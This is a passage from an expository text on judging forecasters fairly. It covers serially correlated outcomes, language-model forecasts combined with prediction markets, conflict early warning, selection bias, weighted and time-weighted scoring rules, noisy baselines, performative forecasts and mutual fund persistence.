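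That test, like most others for categorical forecasts, assumes that each outcome is independent of the last. *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables* (Pesaran and Timmermann, working paper 2006, journal version 2009) examines what happens when outcomes persist, as recessions and bull markets do. In its simulations, the ordinary tests were "severely oversized", meaning they detected skill far too often when there was none.

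The 1992 test can give a significant result for random guesses when both the market and the forecasts keep the same direction for months at a time. In a constructed example, a market goes through ten spells of ten months each, five rising and five falling. A forecaster with no information picks five spells at random and says "up" throughout them, and "down" throughout the rest. If she is right in six spells, she is right in 60 months out of 100, and the test statistic is 2.01, just significant at the 5% level. But she made only ten separate guesses, and a forecaster who guesses this way will get at least six spells right half of the time.

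Pesaran and Timmermann offer two remedies, both based on the fact that the 1992 test is almost the same as a regression of the actual direction on the predicted one. The first widens the standard errors to allow for the correlation between neighbouring months. The second adds the previous outcomes and forecasts to the regression. Pesaran and Timmermann found that the second usually gives false alarms at the intended rate, unless the forecasts have many categories and the sample is small.

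The second remedy also deals with copying. In the same market, if the rising and falling spells alternate, Ben could forecast each month that prices will move in the same direction as last month. He would be right in 91 months out of 100, missing only the nine turns. Because his forecasts are related to the outcomes, he could still appear skilled in a test that only widened the standard errors. Once the scorer includes last month's direction in the regression, his forecast explains nothing more.

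### When a language model improves an existing forecast

People who use a prediction market already have a forecast and want to know whether a language model can improve it. The AIA Forecaster did worse than the market but improved the forecast when combined with it, which suggests that a model's own accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will help. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) examines this using 4,974 resolved yes/no questions, with existing forecasts from prediction markets, groups of human forecasters and simple statistical models.

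Tiwari and colleagues used four open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. They gave the models each question, the date and the rules for settling it, but not web search or the existing forecast. They then combined the forecasts with a method related to the regression above. They set separate weights for each source of questions, using only questions that had resolved by the forecast date, and pulled the weights towards an overall average where a source had few questions.

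| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 | — |
| Best single language model | 0.0946 | 24.94% worse |
| Combination, same weights everywhere | 0.0743 | 1.91% better |
| Combination, separate weights for each source | 0.0732 | 3.35% better |

The 95% confidence interval for the last improvement runs from 1.80% to 4.90%. Although the best model was far less accurate than the existing forecasts, the models together improved those forecasts a little.

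Part of such an improvement could come from recalibrating the existing forecasts, which requires no language model. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recalibrated the existing forecasts before comparing them with the combination. When they applied the same kind of recalibration to both, the combination was still about 3.1% better.

In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read official notices about Australia's electricity market. They then tested whether adding its readings to a statistical model improved forecasts of price spikes. Refitting a model with extra inputs can improve its calibration even if the inputs are worthless, so they also refitted the model without the notices. In day-ahead forecasts from 2022 to 2024, the notices seemed to help, but simple fixed rules for reading them helped almost as much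 as the language model. In a later test period with only five spikes, the gain over the model refitted without the notices was 0.37%, with a confidence interval from −9.74% to 1.39%.

In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, language models helped less where many people had already contributed to the forecast. The combination gave the models a net weight of 0.20 on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and 0.03 on the quarter with the most. The gain on Polymarket, a large prediction market, was too small to distinguish from zero. One likely reason is that a busy market already reflects most of what a language model could add, but busy and quiet markets may also differ in other ways.

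Showing the models the existing forecast cut the benefit of combining it with their own by about half, from a Brier score improvement of 0.00153 to 0.00072. Presumably the models moved towards the number they were shown. An organisation that plans to combine forecasts should therefore collect the model's forecast before showing the model the existing one, even though a model that can see the market price will probably look more accurate on its own.

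The evidence has two weaknesses. First, Tiwari and colleagues asked the models about past events, and although they left at least 31 days between each model's stated knowledge cutoff and the forecast date, they could not rule out that some answers were in the training data. Second, on 1,173 later questions that they set aside as a check, the combination improved the Brier score by 0.0023, close to the main result of 0.0025, but the confidence interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) included zero.

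## Checking onsets, turning points and lead time

Over ten months of interest-rate forecasts, Ada's average gain over Ben was zero, although she was far ahead of him in the only month when the rate rose. In many records, the evidence about who saw changes coming is similarly confined to a few periods. A scorer who wants that evidence has to look at those periods separately and choose them without favouring forecasters who always predict a change.

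### Outbreaks of armed conflict

Armed conflict is a good test because violence is persistent. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) counted 2,112 outbreaks in more than 190 countries since 1989, defining an outbreak as a month with at least one conflict death after a month with none. Just after a conflict ends, the chance of a new outbreak is close to 40%, and almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict. In countries that have been at peace for ten years, the monthly risk is about 0.2%. They call predicting outbreaks in these countries the hard problem.

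They compared three models. The history model used three numbers for each country: the months since its last conflict death, since its last month with at least 50 deaths, and since its last month with at least 500. The text model used the topics of more than 4 million newspaper articles, such as how much of a country's coverage concerned terrorism or trade. The third model used both. From February 2005 to August 2020, each model forecast the next month using only earlier data.

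The measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that ended in an outbreak than to one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | All cases | Countries without a conflict death for ten years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.92 | 0.53 (0.44–0.63) |
| Text | 0.84 | 0.79 (0.72–0.86) |
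| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 (0.71–0.86) |

Both columns show scores for the same forecasts. Across all cases, adding newspaper coverage to three measures of past violence doesn't seem to improve the forecasts. In long-peaceful countries, the history model does little better than guessing, and all of the combined model's accuracy comes from the newspaper coverage. Before outbreaks in these countries, newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism as in peaceful months.

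A warning system with an AUC of 0.79 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 60% of outbreaks in long-peaceful countries and raises an alarm in 20% of the months without one, which is roughly consistent with that AUC. Among 10,000 country-months, about 20 would have outbreaks. The system would catch 12 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so one warning in 167 would be right. That may be accurate enough for deciding which embassies to call, but not for deciding where to send peacekeepers. Mueller and Rauh therefore recommend setting the alarm threshold by weighing the cost of intervening against the harm from a missed war.

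They also tried forecasting a year ahead, and the AUC for long-peaceful countries fell only to 0.73. But this model predicts whether an outbreak will occur at any time in the next twelve months, so some of the outbreaks it correctly predicted may have started only weeks after the forecast.

### Knowing where but not when

A model can score well on outbreaks without being able to predict their timing. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019) forecast violence a year ahead in Indonesian subdistricts and Colombian municipalities. They chose these countries because their local data are among the best in the developing world, with hundreds of possible predictors for each place. They tried to predict which places would have at least five violent incidents, and which would see a sharp increase, meaning a rise of at least one standard deviation over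 the previous year (about 4.7 incidents in Indonesia and 3.4 in Colombia). The forecasting results are given as AUCs.

| Information used | Five or more incidents, Indonesia | Five or more incidents, Colombia | Sharp increase, Indonesia | Sharp increase, Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.935 | 0.916 | 0.841 | 0.798 |
| The same outcome last year | 0.808 | 0.748 | 0.527 | 0.521 |
| Features that never change in the data | 0.920 | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.768 |

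The full models seem to predict sharp increases quite well, and far better than a simple copier would, but the last row shows that features such as rugged terrain do almost as well. Terrain doesn't change from year to year, so it can't indicate which year will be violent. The models had mostly learned which places are prone to sharp increases, and they performed especially poorly when Blattman and colleagues used them to predict how far each place would depart from its own average. Adding shocks that do change from year to year, such as weather and commodity prices, seldom helped.

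Suppose a fifth of places have a sharp increase in 15% of years and the rest have one in 1% of years. A forecaster who knows only which group each place belongs to has an AUC of 0.81, even though she is guessing within each group. This is the same problem as with the two towns with different rainfall, and a similar remedy is to compare each place with its own record in other years.

Mueller and Rauh's 0.79 may partly have the same explanation, since some long-peaceful countries are riskier than others and get different news coverage. But they report that many topics shift before outbreaks even after allowing for fixed differences between countries. So the newspapers probably contain some information about timing, but the AUC doesn't show how much.

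### The no-change forecast as a competitor

The VIEWS project, which produces an early-warning system for political violence, has held two forecasting competitions. In the first, entrants predicted changes in the number of conflict deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the models were less accurate than a forecast of no change on common measures. Even very sophisticated models missed outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

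For the second competition, 13 teams forecast the number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They gave a whole spread of probabilities instead of a single number. They also made forecasts for 2018–2023 as a test, with data that stopped in the October before each year. The organisers left the full ranking to a later article, but their choice of baselines is instructive:

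- zero deaths everywhere;
- the last known monthly figure, with some random spread around it;
- the country's figures for the past twelve months, each treated as equally likely.

The third baseline is harder to beat than it looks because it follows recent violence and also allows for uncertainty. The organisers added it on their scoring committee's advice after the competition had begun. They kept it for information only because the entrants had not known about it from the start.

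About 87% of country-months have no deaths, so the zero baseline is usually exactly right. Its CRPS for a country-month is the number of deaths, and it averaged 56.84 over the six test years, all of it from the other 13% of country-months. The baseline's score therefore depends on how violent a year is, and Hegre and colleagues warn that scores vary considerably over time.

### Choosing cases by their outcomes

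Grading forecasters only on the wars, without the quiet months, can change how they rank. To explain the CRPS, Hegre and colleagues compare two forecasts. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. The second gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. The last two rows of the table show how their ranking depends on the mix of cases.

| Months scored | Calm forecast | Alarmed forecast |
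|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 1.0 | 30.0 |
| 101 deaths | 81.8 | 30.0 |
| Half of each | 41.4 | 30.0 |
| 87% with no deaths, 13% with 101 | 11.5 | 30.0 |

The alarmed forecast scores better than the calm one if the scorer looks only at violent months, or picks equal numbers of violent and quiet ones. The calm forecast scores much better when quiet months are as common in the sample as they really are.

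Lerch and colleagues called this the forecaster's dilemma, because checking forecasts only after a disaster rewards anyone who always predicts one. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, shows that a milder form of the problem remains when the scorer keeps every case but sorts them by outcome. Suppose a shop sells either 8 or 12 boxes of strawberries a day, with equal chances, and nobody can tell which in advance. The best forecast of average sales is 10. This forecast looks too low on days when the shop sold 12 and too high on days when it sold 8, so a manager who sorts days by sales will conclude that the forecaster is too timid. If the forecaster responds with bolder guesses, the forecasts get worse.

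Tichy's remedy is to sort cases by what the forecaster said. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance of a financial crisis in each of fifty years, the scorer keeps all the false alarms in the count and checks whether crises came in about five of those years.

More generally, a scorer can select cases by anything known at the issue date. Mueller and Rauh's hard cases qualify, because a government knows whether a country has been peaceful for ten years, and their sample includes the many months when peace continued. For interest rates, the scorer might select every month in which Ada and Ben disagreed by more than 20 percentage points. The months before the rate rose would not be a fair sample, because nobody could have identified them in advance.

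### Systems that collapsed by chance

Scientists who study lakes, fisheries and climates look for statistical signs that a system is nearing a tipping point. Two popular signs are rising variance (the system swings more widely) and rising autocorrelation (each value stays closer to the one before). Researchers often test these signs on past collapses because they can't rerun events like the end of an ice age.

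Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, tested this practice on a simulated population that normally returned to a stable size but died out if it fell below a threshold. They kept the conditions constant, so there was no approaching tipping point to warn of, but the population still collapsed by chance in 266 runs. In the period just before the collapse, many of these runs showed significantly stronger upward trends in the two signs than runs that had not collapsed.

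This happens because the population always tends to return to its stable size. It can cross the threshold by chance only through a quick run of steps in the same direction, which raises both the variance and the autocorrelation. A researcher who selects systems that collapsed therefore selects the ones with such runs. Boettiger and Hastings also tried a stricter test, which looked for the particular pattern expected near a tipping point. It gave no false signals in the 266 cases, though they caution that the same bias can affect it.

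They compare the mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court confuses the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. Here the researcher confuses how often a sign precedes a collapse with how often a collapse follows the sign. Suppose 200 of 20,000 stable systems collapse by chance, and the sign appears before half of those collapses and in 5% of the other systems. A researcher who studied only the collapses would find the sign before half of them. Somebody watching all 20,000 systems would have seen it 1,090 times, 990 of them false alarms, so a collapse would have followed the sign only 9% of the time.

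The same selection can make Ben appear to foresee peaks. Suppose a scorer picks out the months when his index, which keeps nine-tenths of the previous month's value, reached 3, an unusually high level. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the index averaged 2.43 two months before those peaks and 2.7 one month before. Ben's forecasts averaged 2.43 for the peak months, up from 2.19 for the month before. They rose only because he was copying the index, which had been climbing on average because the scorer chose months when it ended up high.

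### Weights that keep a score honest

A scorer may still want outbreaks to count for more than quiet months. If she multiplies the penalty by a larger number whenever an outbreak happens, she encourages exaggeration. With Brier scores, a forecaster who believes the chance is q, and whose penalty counts w times as much if the event happens, does best by reporting

w·q ÷ (w·q + 1 − q)

If outbreaks count nine times as much, someone who believes 10% should say 50%.

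Weights do no harm if the scorer fixes them before the outcome and the forecasts can't affect them. She could count every month in a long-peaceful country five times, whether or not violence breaks out there. For forecasts of numbers, she can put the weight on levels of the outcome instead of on cases:

weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) · (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) and y mean the same as in the ordinary CRPS. If w(x) is 1 above 100 deaths and 0 below, the score measures only how well the forecaster judged the chances of exceeding each level above 100. Quiet months are still scored, so a forecaster who gave a high chance of 500 deaths gets a worse score when nobody dies. The score remains proper because it adds up Brier scores with fixed weights.

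### When growth breaks off

Epidemics and speculative booms have a different kind of turning point, where rapid growth suddenly reverses. Here the choice of score can decide which forecasters look best. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested language models on simulated worlds from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. They gave each model a report on a game in progress and had it forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population. Some forecasts were probabilities of an event, which they graded by Brier score, and others were spreads of possible values, which they graded by CRPS.

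They then compared the models' accuracy with their general capability, measured by an index of standard tests. The correlation could range from −1, if more capable models always forecast worse, to 1, if they always forecast better. It was +0.45 by Brier score. It was +0.67 by CRPS at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest. The 95% interval for the last figure, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero.

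More capable models raised the top of their range to follow the growth they had seen, and left the bottom where it was. When growth broke off, the top of the range was far too high. This can improve a model's Brier score while ruining its CRPS. In a made-up example, an epidemic ends with 50 cases. One model had given a 60% chance of 50 cases and a 40% chance of 200. Another had given a 70% chance of 50 and a 30% chance of 5,000. On the question "will there be more than 100 cases?", the second model has the better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.16. But its CRPS is much worse, about 446 compared with 24, because the CRPS also depends on how far the wrong answer was from the outcome.

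To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention stopped them. The correlation between capability and CRPS accuracy was −0.62. In a comparison series that grew linearly before a similar fall, it was +0.61. So a sudden reversal puts the more capable models at a disadvantage when growth has been accelerating, but not on its own.

The pattern also appeared in real Covid-19 figures, with a correlation of −0.54. The models were given 60 days of new case counts from each of 60 countries, without labels, and forecast 30 to 210 days ahead. However, Merrill and colleagues had selected the Covid-19 series, along with series on house prices and hyperinflation, because the trend later changed. This is the reverse of the problem with the alarmed forecast. The sample favours caution because it leaves out the cases where growth continued, so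 a model that gave continued growth a sensible chance gets no credit for them.

Their measles data avoid this problem because they did not select seasons for severity or sudden change. The data cover 1,339 seasons of American state records from 1928 to 1962. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41), while Brier scores showed no clear relationship with capability. These results are the better evidence that the extra confidence in growth was a mistake.

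Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. Giving them the country and start date of a Covid-19 series raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The improvement may have come from better reasoning about epidemics or from recall of what happened next, which may have been in the training data. With hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference, although the models identified the crisis in answer to 46 of 48 direct questions.

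### Shifting the forecasts in time

A common check for copying shifts the forecasts backwards and forwards in time to find where they best fit the outcomes. If they match last month's outcome better than the one they were meant to predict, the scorer concludes that the forecaster is copying. On a persistent series, forecasters with real foresight also fail this check.

The table compares Ben's correlations with those of the version of Ada who starts from nine-tenths of last month's index and also foresees a quarter of the variance of each shock.

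| Correlation between | Ben | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and last month's outcome | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Forecast and the outcome it was for | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| The same, after subtracting the baseline from both | None | 0.50 |

Both forecasters' predictions fit last month's index better than the index they were forecasting, so the check would classify both as copiers. Ada fails because last month's value is most of what anyone can know about this month's index, and a good forecast has to reflect it.

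Wildi (2026) gives a more striking case in *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier*. For a series built from ten successive shocks of declining weight, he takes the five-step-ahead forecast with the smallest mean squared error possible given the available information. Its correlation is 0.86 with the current value but, by his formula, only about 0.51 with the value it is meant to predict. On a chart, even this forecast doesn't appear to lead the series at all.

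The check works if the scorer compares changes. She subtracts the baseline, 0.9 times last month's value, from both the forecast and the outcome. This reduces Ada's forecast to her view of the coming shock, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the actual shock, and Ben's forecast to zero. Subtracting last month's value itself works nearly as well, but it leaves Ben with a correlation of 0.22 because he correctly expects the index to drift back towards its mean.

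A forecast can also visibly run ahead of a series without any foresight. Wildi shows how to make a forecast lead by reducing its correlation with the current value, which also makes it less accurate. In his example, the best forecast that is uncorrelated with the current value has a correlation of only about 0.26 with its target, half that of the ordinary forecast. Both forecasts use the same past data, so the lead doesn't mean the forecaster has learned anything new about the future. A user who badly needs early signals may still find the lead worth the lost accuracy.

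### Rewarding early accuracy

When forecasters can update, a scorer may want to give more credit for being right early. She can do so with a weighted average:

time-weighted score = Σ w(t) · S(t) ÷ Σ w(t)

S(t) is the score of the forecast that stood at time t, and w(t) is larger the further t is from the end of the question.

Suppose a question runs for twelve months and the event happens at the end. Ada says 65% throughout. Ben says 40% for three months, then 95% after a public announcement makes the event very likely. With equal weights, Ben has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.092 to 0.123. If the first month counts twelve times as much as the last, with the weights falling by one each month, Ada has the better score, 0.123 to 0.154. The weights don't reward boldness regardless of accuracy, because if the event had not happened, Ada's early 65% would have scored worse than Ben's 40%.

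Closing questions early can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and close as soon as it does. Suppose a ten-month question is about an event that has a 50% chance of happening in the first month and cannot happen later. If the scorer averages over the months when the question was open, the first month's forecast determines the whole score if the event happens, but only a tenth of it otherwise. A forecaster who believes 50% then gets the best expected score by reporting 91%. The scorer can prevent this by always dividing by the planned ten months and giving everyone a penalty of zero for the months after the event.

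Time weights don't show whether an early forecast contained anything new, so the scorer also needs a baseline issued on the same day. She can report the average gain over that baseline separately for each lead time, such as twelve, six and three months. A forecaster who only copies up-to-date information will show no gain at any lead time. A forecaster who gains at three months but not at six gives warnings that are useful only to people who can act within three months.

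## When baseline controls mislead

If a forecast still helps to predict outcomes after the scorer has controlled for a baseline, the forecaster appears to have known something that past outcomes could not have told her. That inference is only safe under four conditions:

- The baseline contains all the information about past outcomes that was available on the issue date.
- The scorer has measured those outcomes accurately.
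- The baseline has the right form, such as a trend for a series that grows steadily.
- Nothing in the baseline came from the forecaster herself.

A stale, noisy or badly shaped baseline usually makes a forecaster who only copies others seem to have foresight. But a baseline that includes a forecaster's own contribution hides real foresight.

### Two noisy readings of one number

Ben got his 45% skill score because the scorer's baseline was out of date, but noise can mislead her even when it is current. Suppose the index still keeps nine-tenths of last month's value and has a variance of 1, but nobody can see last month's value exactly. The scorer takes her baseline from one survey and Ben copies his forecast from another. Each survey reports the true value plus a random error with a variance of 0.25, and the two errors are unrelated.

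The scorer now regresses outcomes on the baseline and Ben's forecast. Both get the same weight:

weight = 0.9 ÷ (1.25 + 1) = 0.4

Here 0.9 is the covariance between each survey and the next month's index, 1.25 is the variance of each survey, and 1 is the covariance between the two surveys. Ben's forecast gets a weight of 0.4 even though he knows nothing about the coming shock.

The arithmetic is correct. Two surveys together give a better estimate of last month's value than one does, so they also give a better prediction of this month's. Adding Ben's forecast to the baseline cuts the mean squared error by 20%, from 0.352 to 0.280, entirely because it adds information about last month. Ben's weight would typically be two standard errors above zero after about 15 months and five after 100.

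How much foresight he seems to have depends on the quality of the scorer's survey. In this table, the error in Ben's survey always has a variance of 0.25.

| Error variance in the scorer's survey | Weight on the baseline | Weight on Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The problem is common wherever researchers say they have controlled for something. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, so they are correlated (0.49 in a simulation of 120 days). Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. But controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, leaves a correlation of 0.33. In 92% of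 10,000 simulations, ice cream sales falsely appeared to add information about deaths.

Collecting more data makes false findings more likely, because even a small leftover relationship can be detected in a large sample. For a study with 30,000 observations and fairly weak correlations, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false-positive rate of 25% with good measurements and 76% with poor ones, instead of the intended 5%. The rate usually peaks at middling accuracy, because very noisy measurements hide every relationship and very accurate ones leave little to misattribute.

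They also consider two noisy measures of the same thing, which is Ben's situation. With 300 observations and measures of conventionally good quality, both measures seemed to contribute separately more than 65% of the time.

### Correcting for the noise

The best remedy is a more accurate baseline. If none exists, the scorer can average several measurements of the last outcome. Averaging two surveys like her first one lowers the weight on Ben's forecast from 0.40 to 0.28. Averaging four lowers it to 0.17, and averaging ten lowers it to 0.08.

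She can also correct for measurement error using the baseline's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects real differences. Here it is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. If she has two surveys with unrelated errors, she can estimate reliability from the correlation between them. She removes the error from the baseline's variance before she calculates the weights. With the correct reliability, the baseline gets a weight of 0.9 and Ben gets zero.

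The correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed reliability, however. Ben's weight is 0.28 if the scorer assumes a reliability of 0.9, and −0.33 if she assumes 0.75. Westfall and Yarkoni therefore recommend trying a range of values when the reliability is unknown, and reporting where the conclusion changes. In their example, two agreeableness questionnaires seemed to contribute separately to predicting drug use only if both had reliabilities of at least 0.92. The estimates from the data were 0.73 and 0.79, so the data did not support the apparent finding.

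When there are several readings of the control, one recommended approach is a structural equation model, which estimates the unobserved true value and its relationship to the outcome together. These models need more data than ordinary regression. In one simulation, detecting a modest real contribution (a partial correlation of 0.2) 80% of the time took about 200 observations with a perfectly measured control, 400 with a reliability of 0.8, and 2,300 with a reliability of 0.4, and few forecasters have records that long.

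Noise in the outcome does less harm than noise in the baseline. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) prove in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* that noise in the outcome leaves the expected difference between two forecasters' squared errors unchanged, provided that the measurement error averages zero given what was known beforehand. With absolute errors, the same kind of noise can favor the worse forecaster. Suppose the true outcome is 0, but the published figure is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 the other time, which averages 0. A forecaster who says 0 is right, but her average absolute error against the published figures is 1.8, compared with 1.0 for someone who says −1. Her average squared error is still lower, at 9 compared with 10, and the difference of 1 is the same as it would be against the true outcome.

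Even with squared errors, a noisy outcome makes real differences between forecasts harder to detect. Hoga and Dimitriadis found stronger evidence that shorter-range forecasts of American GDP growth were more accurate than longer-range ones when they used a more precise measure of growth.

### Knowing the present better than the scorer

Suppose Ben pays for a better survey, with an error variance of 0.05, while the scorer's still has 0.25. His forecast now gets a weight of 0.72 and the baseline only 0.14. A company deciding today how much stock to order might gladly pay for his forecasts, because his survey measures the current market more accurately than the public data do, but they will never warn it of a change that has not started.

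The scorer can often tell the difference by adding an accurate figure for last month to the regression once one exists. If Ben's weight falls to about zero, he only knew the present better than she did. Ada, who also foresees part of the coming shock, would keep a weight above zero.

A revised figure would be unfair as a competitor, but it is a legitimate control here because the scorer already knows that Ben beat the information available at the time. She now wants to know whether his advantage concerned last month or this one. She should report both results, since many users need a good nowcast more than a forecast.

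Statistics offices sometimes revise a month's figure based partly on data from later months, for example when they re-estimate seasonal patterns. February's final figure may then contain some information about March, and controlling for it would take credit away from Ada. A revision based only on late survey returns for February does not have this problem.

### Baselines that have already absorbed the forecast

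*Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* cautions that controlling for a variable merely because it correlates with the effect of interest can introduce bias as easily as remove it. This caution applies to a market price taken after the forecast comes out, which is a tempting control because it predicts outcomes so well.

Suppose a market gives an event a 20% chance. Ada correctly believes that the chance is 50% and publishes her forecast. Traders find it convincing and push the price up to 45%. Her expected Brier gain is (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 over the 20% price, as in the earlier example, but only (0.5 − 0.45)² = 0.0025 over the 45% price. A scorer who waits and uses the later price as the baseline removes 97% of her credit because she persuaded traders.

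The late baseline also reduces the penalty for bad forecasters. If the true chance was 20% all along, Ada's penalty for forecasting 50% should be 0.09. Measured against a price that she has raised to 45%, her penalty is only 0.0275.

The remedy is to use the last price before publication. This requires accurate publication times. Late time stamps caused the same problem in the dispute over stock analysts, because prices had already reacted by the recorded time. A tournament can also collect forecasts privately and publish them only after recording the price.

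When the baseline is a crowd average, the scorer should leave out the forecaster being scored. If nine people say 20% and Ada says 50%, the average of all ten is 23%. Using that as the baseline instead of the others' 20% lowers her expected gain from 0.09 to 0.073. If the other nine have read her forecast and moved towards it, leaving her out does not help, and their earlier forecasts are the better baseline.

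### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) describes an event that has an 80% chance of happening if nobody intervenes and a 25% chance if somebody does. An authority intervenes whenever the forecast is above 50%. No single probability can be right, because a forecast of 80% triggers the intervention and lowers the chance to 25%, while a forecast of 25% prevents the intervention and leaves the chance at 80%.

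Suppose the event is an epidemic and Ada forecasts an 80% chance of it. The authority acts on her warning and cuts the risk by more than two-thirds, so her expected Brier score is 0.49. A baseline forecast of 20%, based on the recent quiet, has an expected score of 0.19, so Ada's score gain is −0.30. Her best expected score would have come from forecasting 50%, but then the authority would have done nothing.

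Boeken and colleagues propose asking for forecasts that depend on the action taken. Ada would say "80% without an intervention, 25% with one", and the scorer would grade only the forecast that applied. That removes her penalty, but it cannot give her credit for foreseeing the epidemic that the authority prevented, because nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. To check the 80%, the scorer would need similar cases in which nobody intervened.

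Conditional forecasts can also tempt forecasters to steer the decision. In one example from Boeken and colleagues, the honest pair of forecasts leads to an action whose two possible results are equally likely, and earns a Brier score of 0.25. A dishonest pair leads to an action whose result is easier to predict, and earns a better score of 0.21. One solution is to measure how far each forecast was from the actual frequency under the action taken, which removes the reward for steering toward predictable results. This requires at least two observations of every action that occurs.

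Central banks face a milder version of the problem. Federal Reserve staff forecast inflation in a document long known as the Greenbook, which policymakers use to set interest rates, and those rates then affect inflation. In the extreme case, the staff would forecast what inflation would be if rates stayed the same, and policymakers would offset every predicted rise. Inflation would then vary only for unforeseen reasons, and even excellent forecasts would get a weight of zero in a regression predicting inflation.

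*Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) shows that even a forecaster who allows for the policy response can fail the usual tests. If she is unsure how strongly policymakers will react, a more extreme forecast makes the outcome less predictable, because it prompts a larger response of uncertain size. She minimises her expected squared error by making her forecast less extreme than what she actually expects. This biases her forecasts and moves the slope in the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression away from 1.

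The slope for the Greenbook's year-ahead inflation forecasts was around 1 in the late 1980s, turned negative by the mid-2000s and later became indistinguishable from zero. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu do not claim that feedback is the only explanation, and the staff may also have become worse at forecasting. A scorer who saw only the regression could not tell these explanations apart.

### Skill and luck among mutual funds

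In research on mutual funds, changing the baseline changed the conclusion. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1993), in *Hot Hands in Mutual Funds*, found that funds that had recently outperformed their peers tended to keep doing so, most clearly over one year. A natural explanation was that some managers could pick shares.

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, studied 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that had closed. On 1 January each year, he sorted the funds into ten groups by the previous year's return. Over the following year, the group with the highest previous returns beat the group with the lowest by 0.67 percentage points a month, or about 8 points a year.

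A baseline that adjusted only for how strongly each fund moved with the stock market explained none of this gap. Measured against that baseline, last year's best funds seemed to beat the market by 2.6% a year. Carhart then also adjusted for the size of the companies a fund held, how cheap their shares were relative to the companies' accounts, and how the shares had performed over the past year. The last adjustment matters because shares that have risen strongly tend to keep outperforming for a while, an effect known as momentum.

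| Explanation of the gap | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Past-year share returns (momentum) | about 3.7 |
| Company size and cheapness | about 0.9 |
| Funds' expenses | 0.7 |
| Trading costs | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | 1.7 |

Momentum alone therefore accounted for a little under half of the apparent persistence. Most of the unexplained part came from the worst funds, which kept doing badly. The gap between the best group and the second-worst was 5.4 points, and Carhart could explain all but 0.1 points of it.

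Carhart thinks the control showed that the top funds had been lucky. With so many funds, some will happen to hold last year's winning shares, and if they keep them, they will probably do well again. More than 80% of the funds in the top group dropped out of it each year, which is hard to reconcile with lasting talent. Funds that appeared to be deliberately following momentum did not earn substantially more than funds that did the opposite.

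One can also argue that following the trend was a choice that deserved credit. Carhart cites Grinblatt, Titman and Wermers, who found that funds following momentum strategies did better before fees and trading costs. He believes that these costs cancelled out the gains, so the two findings may be compatible. A manager could choose a profitable strategy while her investors got nothing from it. Carhart also admits that he could identify momentum funds only imperfectly.

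Carhart's baseline also raises a hindsight problem. Past share prices were public throughout, but Jegadeesh and Titman's study establishing the momentum effect appeared only in 1993, the last year of Carhart's data. A manager who had worked out the rule in 1970 would have known something most of her competitors did not, yet she gets no credit for it under Carhart's baseline.

Whether to control for momentum depends on what the scorer wants to know. Momentum uses only past prices, so it counts as robustness in the terms used here, and removing it is right for a test of anticipation. Removing it doesn't show that the manager had no skill. But the high turnover in the top group suggests that most of its funds had not found a rule and stuck to it.

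Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, object to measuring skill by returns. Investors who spot a good manager give her more money, and high returns are harder to earn with a larger fund. Her advantage shrinks because people have recognised it, much as Ada's gain shrank when traders followed her forecast. Berk and van Binsbergen instead multiply a fund's return above its baseline, before fees, by the fund's size. By this measure, the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted for up to ten years.

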